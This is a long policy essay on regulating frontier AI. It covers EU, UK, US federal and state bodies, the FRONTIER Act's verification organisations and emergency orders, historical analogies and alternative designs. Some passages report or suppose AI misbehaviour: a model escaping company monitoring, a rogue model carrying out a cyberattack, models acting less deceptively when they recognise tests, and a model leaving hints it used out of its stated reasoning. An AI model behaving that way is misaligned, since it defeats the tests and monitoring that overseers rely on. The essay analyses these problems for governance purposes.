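The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The office decides whether to act on an alert. It must inform a board of the member states' representatives before acting, and may then use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel can raise a subject itself, whereas an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration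 answers the questions the agency puts to it. In the case of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the agency left out the most important question.

Members of the panel must be independent of AI developers. They serve in a personal capacity, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. It allows at most three members from any country. But completely independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models at their developers' invitation, and another, Miles Brundage, used to work for OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a history would leave the panel with much less practical knowledge. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and about AI that improves itself.

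The AI Office's position inside the Commission is a bigger worry, because the Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. The office recently invited European companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt AI. It does little promotion compared with the Atomic Energy Commission, and it has less reason to protect the largest companies it oversees because they are American. But a trade dispute with Washington could give the Commission's leaders a reason to go easy on those companies, and no law protects the office's staff from being told to do so.

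### Britain's testers

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more money than its American counterpart and a larger technical staff than most governments could assemble, but developers give it access to their models voluntarily. They have some reason to do so, because its testers can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack.

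Britain's AI Security Institute, like the National Transportation Safety Board, the American crash investigator, cannot order anyone to fix anything. The board has a legal right to examine the wreckage, but the institute has no equivalent right to examine a model. A developer that dislikes one set of results can offer less access next time, which gives the institute a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Ministers can change the institute's work without asking Parliament. When they renamed it, they announced that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

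### The American testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

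According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The same small office also promotes the industry's products abroad, by representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and working for American dominance of international standards.

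In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, left around the same time. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

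In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear the White House will soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

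Woodrow Wilson would not have objected to experts working for a chief who answers to voters, provided the public could see what the chief did. The loss of published results is therefore more serious than the new reporting line. If the centre still published its test results, outsiders could notice when the White House ignored one.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models by federal agencies and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not said how it will check on them. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult companies, consumers and religious groups (Associated Press,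 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The government has nevertheless used compulsion. In June, the same month as the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first use of export controls on a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Congress wrote export law to keep technology from foreign rivals. Developers can learn little from it about how safe a model has to be, and it gives the public little chance to see the evidence.

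### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. No state official tests the models, so the attorney general, who can sue over violations, depends heavily on what companies and whistleblowers disclose.

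New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further and required annual independent safety audits. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of the House from Massachusetts, calls the Illinois law the first in the country to require them and reports that California will soon certify evaluators too. The three states have moved faster than Congress, but Congress can override all of these state measures with one statute.

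### Bodies that only advise

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might go wrong. About 30 countries nominate experts to advise on it. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any, much as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress. Neither group can demand documents from companies. Bengio also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, where his advice can trigger an investigation.

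### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal for a regulator with legal powers is H.R. 9925, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
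| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual outside audit; report confidentially on risks from internal use |
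| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organisation |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a government-licensed private body that assesses an AI developer's safety measures. It judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework. An IVO works continuously, covers models that the developer uses only internally, and reports at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time.

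The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting without real human oversight, or a model that evades control. No test can show whether a faster cure is worth a small chance of an attack on a city, so the IVO would be making a value judgement as well as a technical one.

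Like the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration, an IVO would do a regulator's work, but it would be a separate organisation that has shown its independence from the AI industry. A company that chose an IVO could still put pressure on it. The bill bars developers from making an annual auditor's fee depend on the findings, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.

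An IVO also has a reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe and it gave no warning. The bill does not penalise it for a false alarm, though its client might look for a different IVO. People harmed by a model can sue the IVO only if they can prove wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license IVOs and receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules, but the bill gives the official no special power to hire experts and no money beyond small registration fees. An earlier draft, from June, would have given these duties to the existing testing centre and authorised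 100 million dollars a year, ten times the centre's current budget.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that define each tier but not lower them. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, in two years a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ (10²⁶ ÷ 9), and would have no obligations under the Act. The revenue tests leave another gap. A company that spent 20 billion dollars on a powerful model, used it only internally and sold nothing would fall into the lowest tier, so no IVO would examine the model.

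### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds that a model its client uses internally can escape the company's monitoring and shut down a regional power grid. The July bill would work as follows if the Secretary of Commerce issued an order two days after hearing about it:

| Day | What happens | Who holds the evidence | Who decides | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO concludes that the catastrophic risk is imminent | The developer, which must show the IVO unredacted records and systems | The IVO | The developer can argue, but has no formal appeal |
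| 3 | Deadline for referring the matter to the Secretary | The IVO and the developer; the Under Secretary can demand their files | The Secretary, who may do nothing | Nobody, if the Secretary does nothing |
| 5 | A provisional order takes effect | The Secretary, who must state a preliminary basis | The Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | The developer, beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent |
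| 15 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | The Secretary, who must give the developer everything he relied on | The Secretary, or a hearing officer he appoints | The developer; the Secretary has to justify the order |
| 45 | Deadline for the hearing decision | Both sides | The Secretary | Nobody yet, except on constitutional grounds |
| 49 | A final order takes effect | The Secretary, who publishes his findings with redactions | The Secretary | The developer, in a federal court in Washington |
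| 139 | The final order lapses unless renewed | The Secretary, who needs fresh findings to renew it | The Secretary | The developer, in the same court |

The provisional order would lapse on day 50, which is 45 days after the developer received it, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. A developer could therefore shorten the order by asking for a hearing at once. The Secretary can make a final order only while the provisional one is in force, so in this example he has five days to do so after the latest possible hearing decision. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office mentions only the 45-day limit.

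An order can stop some or all uses of the model and can require a particular safeguard. It normally also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Breaking an order could cost ten million dollars a day, and an executive who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Ordinary violations by a very large developer, such as refusing an IVO access, could cost a million dollars a day. At that rate, a single violation would take about four years to reach 1.5 billion dollars, the largest fine the EU could impose on a company with 50 billion in yearly revenue.

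For the first 49 days in the example, the official who issued the order also decides whether it was justified, and no court can review the evidence. This is a serious power over a company whose business may depend on one model. The 45-day limit and a rule against issuing a second provisional order on the same facts restrict it. Once the order is final, the judges apply the same test as for most agency decisions, which is whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. They do not decide for themselves whether the model could shut down the grid, and the order stays in force during the case unless they suspend it.

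The bill does much less about a Secretary who fails to act. Neither the IVO nor the people who live near the power grid can appeal. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about a referral that the Secretary ignored. State attorneys general can sign up to receive IVOs' referrals, so some of them might find out. They could sue a developer for breaching its duties but could not issue an emergency order. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, so a developer with friends in the White House could use them to put pressure on the Secretary.

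The bill would also benefit developers by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government tried to use another law for that purpose, the developer could go to court. Officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as competition with China.

### Objections and replies

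State governments would lose the most under the bill, because it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing an earlier, broader plan to block state AI laws.

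*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the ban would start immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days to write the licensing rules and, optimistically, licensed an IVO the same day, the largest companies would have another year to hire one, so about 18 months would pass before the duty began.

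The sponsors reply that one national standard is better than fifty different ones, and that they have narrowed the ban. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) quotes a House Democratic commission on AI as saying that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The July bill blocks less but has no end date. It also lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue for penalties. Delaying the ban in each area until the matching federal duty took effect would answer the group's complaint about timing and keep a national standard.

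The bill's wording also leaves unclear whether an obligation that California imposed in 2026 counts as "new". After the *Loper Bright* decision, judges would decide that for themselves. The group fears that courts could extend the ban to laws protecting patients and consumers, but this is less likely because the bill exempts general laws and rules about how people use AI.

The group also objects that developers would still weigh the risks and benefits themselves and decide when to release a dangerous model. Developers would indeed make the release decision, because the bill doesn't require anyone's approval. But a very large developer's IVO would check its assessment of the risks and benefits, often before release, and could alert the government. The objection is stronger for companies in the lower tiers, because their auditors check only whether they kept their own promises.

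The group also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could confidentially report a safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the July bill, unlike the June draft, does not bar their employer from firing them for it. California's protections would probably remain in force, because they fall outside the three areas, but they would not help an engineer in Texas. This looks like the easiest fault to fix, and no sponsor has given a good reason for the omission.

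People who oppose new regulators have a different complaint. The Trump administration argues that even basic rules would give China the lead in AI. Trahan answers that California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the leading companies. Her example shows that a disclosure law didn't drive them out within a year, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to a law that lets an official stop a model. Jay Obernolte's office offered a different defence, that spending thresholds spare small companies from "unnecessary federal red tape". This fairly answers the fear that regulation protects established firms, because the heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies.

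### Revisions and rivals

Trahan announced changes on 1 December. Independent evaluators would get "embedded access" to the largest companies, developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order a specific correction. It could also pause a model when a developer fails to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. She no longer says that the risk must be imminent, so the government could step in earlier but would also have more room to misuse the power.

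Pilots report their near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. But under the July bill, incident reports go to the regulator, and the attorney general can sue over violations. Unless the new text protects people who report their own mistakes, companies will have good reason to define a near miss narrowly. Evaluators embedded in companies would see problems sooner than visiting ones, but they might come to think like the employees they work with.

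A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. Biometric Update points out that the bill provides for annual reports to Congress but no permanent system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford argues that the government needs both testing and incident reporting, because tests before release cannot show everything that happens afterwards. The bill would also give the testing to a department that already promotes nuclear power and runs its own AI research.

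In July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a cyberattack, other House members proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the same incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, led Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, to seek rules on containing models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published her own outline for catastrophic risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

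Anthropic has also circulated a draft, which Politico published in October. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That requirement would protect a developer from a mistaken or vindictive Secretary much better than the FRONTIER Act does, but the model could stay in use during the court case. A compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge to review the evidence within a few days. Safety groups called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that does so.

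None of these proposals has become law. In June a House committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte to give the testing centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that its committees approved over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

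## What the cases share and where AI differs

People on every side of the argument about AI cite older technologies. The main cases differ in who held the evidence and who could challenge or dismiss the experts:

| Case | Who produced the evidence | Who decided | Who could contest it | Who could dismiss the experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1921–65 | Mostly the companies selling it | The companies | Scientists and officials, with no power to stop sales | The companies, which paid most of them | Decades of exposure |
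| Drug approval since 1962 | Drug companies, in trials the FDA can reanalyse | The FDA | Companies, in court; patients, by protest | The president, for the agency's head | Fewer useless drugs, and some good ones late |
| Reactors, 1954–74 | The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and industry | The AEC | Citizens, at hearings after 1957 | The AEC | Hidden doubts; Congress split the agency |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | The FAA, largely through Boeing's employees | Other countries' regulators | Boeing, for its own representatives | 346 deaths |
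| Gene splicing from 1974 | Biologists | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and some cities | Residents, in Cambridge | The health department, for NIH advisers | No known epidemic |
| Embryo research from 1990 | Researchers | Parliament, then a mostly lay authority | MPs, campaigners and courts | Ministers, on limited grounds | A limit that has held |
| Missile-defence advice, 1984–88 | Congress's own analysts | Congress | The Pentagon | A board of legislators | Sound advice; Congress later closed the office |
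| Airline fares, 1938–78 | Mostly the airlines | The Civil Aeronautics Board | Airlines, in court | The president, for stated causes | High fares; Congress abolished the board |
| Interest rates | The Federal Reserve's economists | The Federal Reserve | Congress, by changing the law | The president, for cause | Probably lower inflation |

### Patterns, and the cases that break them

Danger went unnoticed longest where a company held the evidence and could keep selling its product until harm was shown, as with leaded petrol. Drug companies also pay for the trials of their own products, but that system works much better because the FDA can refuse to let a drug be sold. The source of funding seems to matter less than whether a company can hide the results and whether it can sell the product before they arrive.

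Agencies that promote an industry tend to regulate it leniently. The AEC is the clearest example. The NIH, which both funded and regulated most American gene-splicing research, is the exception, since its first rules were stricter than the scientists had asked for. Unlike the AEC, the NIH had no partly built power stations to protect.

Openness usually helped outsiders catch mistakes. But pilots report near misses to NASA, and nuclear plant staff speak frankly to their industry's inspectors, partly because the details stay confidential. Confidentiality seems appropriate when people are admitting errors, but it is much harder to defend when an agency is deciding whether a product is safe.

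Protecting experts from dismissal does not guarantee that they will stand up to the industry they regulate, and some agencies have done so without it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had that protection and served the airlines' interests, while the FDA built a reputation for saying no even though its head never had it.

Most of the strong laws came after deaths. Asilomar and the Warnock Committee came before any deaths, perhaps because few companies yet depended on the technologies they considered. Companies have already invested heavily in AI, which makes such early action harder to repeat.

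### How much the cases can prove

Disasters are easier to study than successes because they lead to lawsuits and public inquiries, which open files that would otherwise stay closed. If Germany had also refused thalidomide, hardly anyone would know Frances Kelsey's name. A regulator that prevents an accident leaves historians almost no evidence, so a collection of famous cases makes regulation look worse than it is. It may also miss less visible failures, such as useful products that nobody developed.

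Outcomes also have many causes. Flying became safer while engines, training and rules all improved, and we cannot observe how safe it would have become without the FAA.

Researchers looking for lessons for advanced AI have mostly picked their cases by intuition. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to be systematic and scored American federal agencies on five measures:

- how many binding words, such as "shall" and "must", their rules contain
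- what share of their staff have doctorates
- how heavily they have fined large companies
- how often their rules mention assessing risk
- how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty.

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with nearly twice the score of the runner-up, the Federal Reserve, on one version of the scale. The search also turned up agencies that AI researchers had neglected, such as the FAA office that oversees commercial space launches.

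The researchers are right to offer the scores as a guide to where to look rather than as a ranking. Weighing uncertain evidence is much of the FDA's work, but the agency scored zero on uncertainty because the measure counts words in its rules. The researchers discarded a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because they couldn't get valid results, though it is probably the most important measure for frontier models. The search relied on rules now in force, so it could not include the AEC or the Civil Aeronautics Board. It also selected agencies for being strict and expert rather than for succeeding, so it can't show whether strictness or expertise helps.

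Agencies write some of their own history, too. In *Historical perspective and better regulatory governance*, Balleisen and Brake (2012) looked at how eight American regulators use the past and found that the history pages on their websites mostly serve as public relations. Professional historians inside agencies can be more critical. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, who wrote much of the best work on the AEC, were both official historians of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They judged the AEC severely, though their employer had little to lose from criticism of the agency it replaced.

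Balleisen and Brake think historians could be most useful in checking the assumptions behind regulators' models. Before 2008, models of mortgage risk were built on the assumption that house prices would not fall across the whole United States, because they had risen steadily since the 1980s. A historian could have pointed out that they fell in the 1930s. But Ben Bernanke, an expert on the Great Depression, joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2002 and did little to change its priorities before the crisis. The public has used general-purpose chatbots widely only since late 2022, so a calm record so far is even weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters than the rise in house prices was.

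### A test for capture

After a disaster, it is easy to accuse the regulator of capture but hard to prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test. The accuser should say what policy would have served the public and show that actual policy shifted from that policy towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that plausibly caused it.

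The Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol easily qualifies as capture, because the archives show that Ethyl obtained a veto over publication. The FDA's faster reviews after 1992 are much harder to call capture, since patients also wanted good drugs sooner. The 737 MAX is a mixed case, because a company can deceive even an agency that does not favour it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. The Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares looks like strong capture, so Congress was right to end it. Even if Boeing had captured the FAA, abolishing the agency would have made flying more dangerous.

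By this standard, nobody has yet shown that AI companies have captured the Commerce Department's testing centre. It stopped publishing its research, but that alone doesn't show that a developer wanted this or brought it about. If AI regulators had to publish a log of their meetings with developers, accusations of capture would be easier to prove or dismiss.

### One model, many uses

Approval before sale works less well for a general-purpose model than for a drug because even the model's makers can't anticipate all its uses, as legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

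*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators judge a particular version of a system in a particular setting. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. But the organisation using the model often lacks the information an evaluator needs. When state auditors examined an algorithmic system at Michigan's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside developer for the data and could not supply all of it on time.

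Tests for dangerous abilities get round part of this problem, but they reveal nothing about whether an employer's screening tool is fair.

### Abilities that change within months

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and expects the price of any given ability to fall about tenfold within a year. Evaluations and legal thresholds can therefore soon be out of date, so certifying a fixed design, as the FAA does, or setting a fixed limit, like Britain's 14-day rule, works less well for AI.

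SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how quickly a fixed legal threshold can become outdated. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than 100 million dollars. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that the cost of that much training would fall from about 155 million dollars in 2024 to 31 million by 2029. At a steady percentage rate of decline, it would drop below 100 million in about 16 months. After that, a developer could train a model above the computing threshold without the bill's rules applying to it. Officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but not the 100-million-dollar one.

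An early draft also covered any model likely to match the performance of one above the limit. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since a firm at the frontier this year will probably still be there next year. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, with duties that depend on a developer's revenue and spending.

### Few experts outside the companies

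Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Universities can rarely afford the computing power. Clair Patterson could check the lead industry's claims in his own laboratory, but an outside scientist can't train a second frontier model to find out how the first one acquired an ability.

A balanced advisory committee is also a weaker safeguard for AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps with the companies' staff, and the two groups often share friends and assumptions about which risks matter. Excluding people who own shares in a developer wouldn't change the assumptions of those who remain. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues welcome more access but object that developers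 still largely set the terms, and they report disputes over what evaluators may publish.

Because frontier AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, a government can monitor it without a huge staff, as Ball points out. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, had to visit dozens of utilities by the 1980s.

### Models that suspect a test

A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behaved deceptively less often when they classified their situation as a test. A good test result may therefore show only that the model recognised the test.

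Language models can learn to recognise when they are being tested, which weakens any system that relies on testing before release, including the FDA's. Cars are a closer precedent than drugs. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to recognise laboratory tests and cut their pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did it deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

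AI regulators could similarly rely more on records of real use and incident reports, but waiting for such evidence is unacceptable for some dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. They could also hide tests among ordinary tasks. Forensic laboratories sometimes test their own analysts this way, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. Hiding tests would be harder with a model that is good at spotting artificial situations.

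### A stronger expert agency

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* argues that rules for new technologies have succeeded only when they combined technical expertise, central oversight and room to adapt. Its first example is steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. An 1838 law required inspections but set no proper standard for them and made boat owners pay the inspectors, and the explosions continued. In 1852 Congress added pressure tests and licences for engineers, and in 1871 it put the inspectors under a single head. The best argument for an agency is that only a government can force every developer to show its evidence and stop those that refuse.

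Hadfield and Clark object that even if an agency can recruit engineers, they will lack the money and incentives to invent new ways of controlling AI. That seems too pessimistic, given the technical team that Britain's AI Security Institute has assembled. The more serious objection in the United States is that, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of any such agency, so one appointment could weaken oversight of every developer at once.

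### Citizens and public challenge

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that scientific advice depends on choices scientists make before the public sees it, such as which risks to study and how much evidence is enough. She proposes a science court in which experts would argue opposing cases and question one another in public, and a jury of citizens would judge the arguments. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz had earlier proposed a court in which scientists would be the judges and would rule only on questions of fact. Pamuk's version suits AI better because many of the hard questions about AI mix facts with values.

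France tried a less adversarial approach in 2019, when it chose 150 citizens by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Over seven sessions, with help from experts, they produced 149 proposals (Ter-Minassian 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*). President Macron had promised to pass these on "without a filter", but the resulting law weakened several of the main ones. Some members also felt that the experts were steering them.

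The philosopher Étienne Klein, whose argument Ter-Minassian sets out, is right that votes can't settle scientific truth, but this is a weak objection to a citizens' assembly that decides how much risk to accept and leaves the measurements to scientists. The bigger weakness of assemblies is their lack of power, as the French case shows. They are also too slow to review each new model, though they could set lasting principles, such as what evidence a developer must show before release.

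### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the results that regulation must achieve and let licensed private firms work out how to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these firms as its regulator, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency. The government would check their results and could revoke their licences. Competition would attract investment in better tests, and a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

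Competing regulators could work well for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes and compare regulators. They fit catastrophic risk badly, because until something goes wrong, nobody can tell whether a regulator has been careful or just lucky. Hadfield and Clark admit that an industry of two or three companies may be too small to support competing regulators, and not many more companies than that work at the frontier of AI. They cite the 737 MAX and the credit-rating agencies as warnings. Before the 2008 crisis, banks could take a risky investment from one rating agency to another until they got the grade they wanted.

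Ball would make the system voluntary. A certified developer could not face an injury lawsuit over customers' misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator lost its licence, all its clients would lose this protection, which gives each of them a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the threat may be too drastic to use, because officials might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits over one company's failure. A company that doubts it could qualify for certification can also stay out.

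Kalkar and colleagues propose a simpler way to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose managers would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they examine. The proposal would probably bring work to organisations like its authors' own, but it deals directly with the conflict of interest that the FRONTIER Act leaves to later regulations.

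Someone would still have to check the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Its model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect company auditors after the Enron scandal. That board is useful but still subject to the usual problems. Former employees of the board who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for using them.

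### Existing agencies and courts

Agencies that already oversee medicines, aircraft and banks know the harms in their own fields, and courts can respond to harm that has occurred instead of guessing. Together they can also handle the many uses of a model better than a single AI regulator could. The main objection is that no existing agency is responsible for a model before someone puts it to a particular use, and a lawsuit normally comes after the injury.

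Ball adds that lawsuits are an erratic way to set standards, because most cases settle and so produce few precedents. Only about half the money paid out reaches the victims, against an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He compares AI developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue merely because the fraudster used a phone. But a telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one. AI developers already monitor their customers for misuse and train models to refuse some requests, so it seems reasonable to expect more of them.

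### Letting AI do some of the regulating

Regulators that can't hire enough experts could use AI themselves. Caputo suggests treating an AI system much as Congress treats an agency, giving it a limited task, a clear principle to follow, and a duty to consider public comments and give reasons. For example, a system could research and draft the threshold above which a model needs a full evaluation, and an accountable official would accept or reject it. The system could also decide where to concentrate safety tests, as long as a person approved any large change.

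Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check a model's reasons more thoroughly than a court can check an official's, but they can't do so reliably yet. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions that contained hints about the answers. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

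The regulator might also have to rent its system from a company it oversees, or use a less capable one. A model's output could favour its maker even if nobody intended it, and the official who signs the decision may not know enough to notice. AI is safer for work that people can check, such as searching thousands of incident reports for similar failures, because an investigator can then read the reports it finds.
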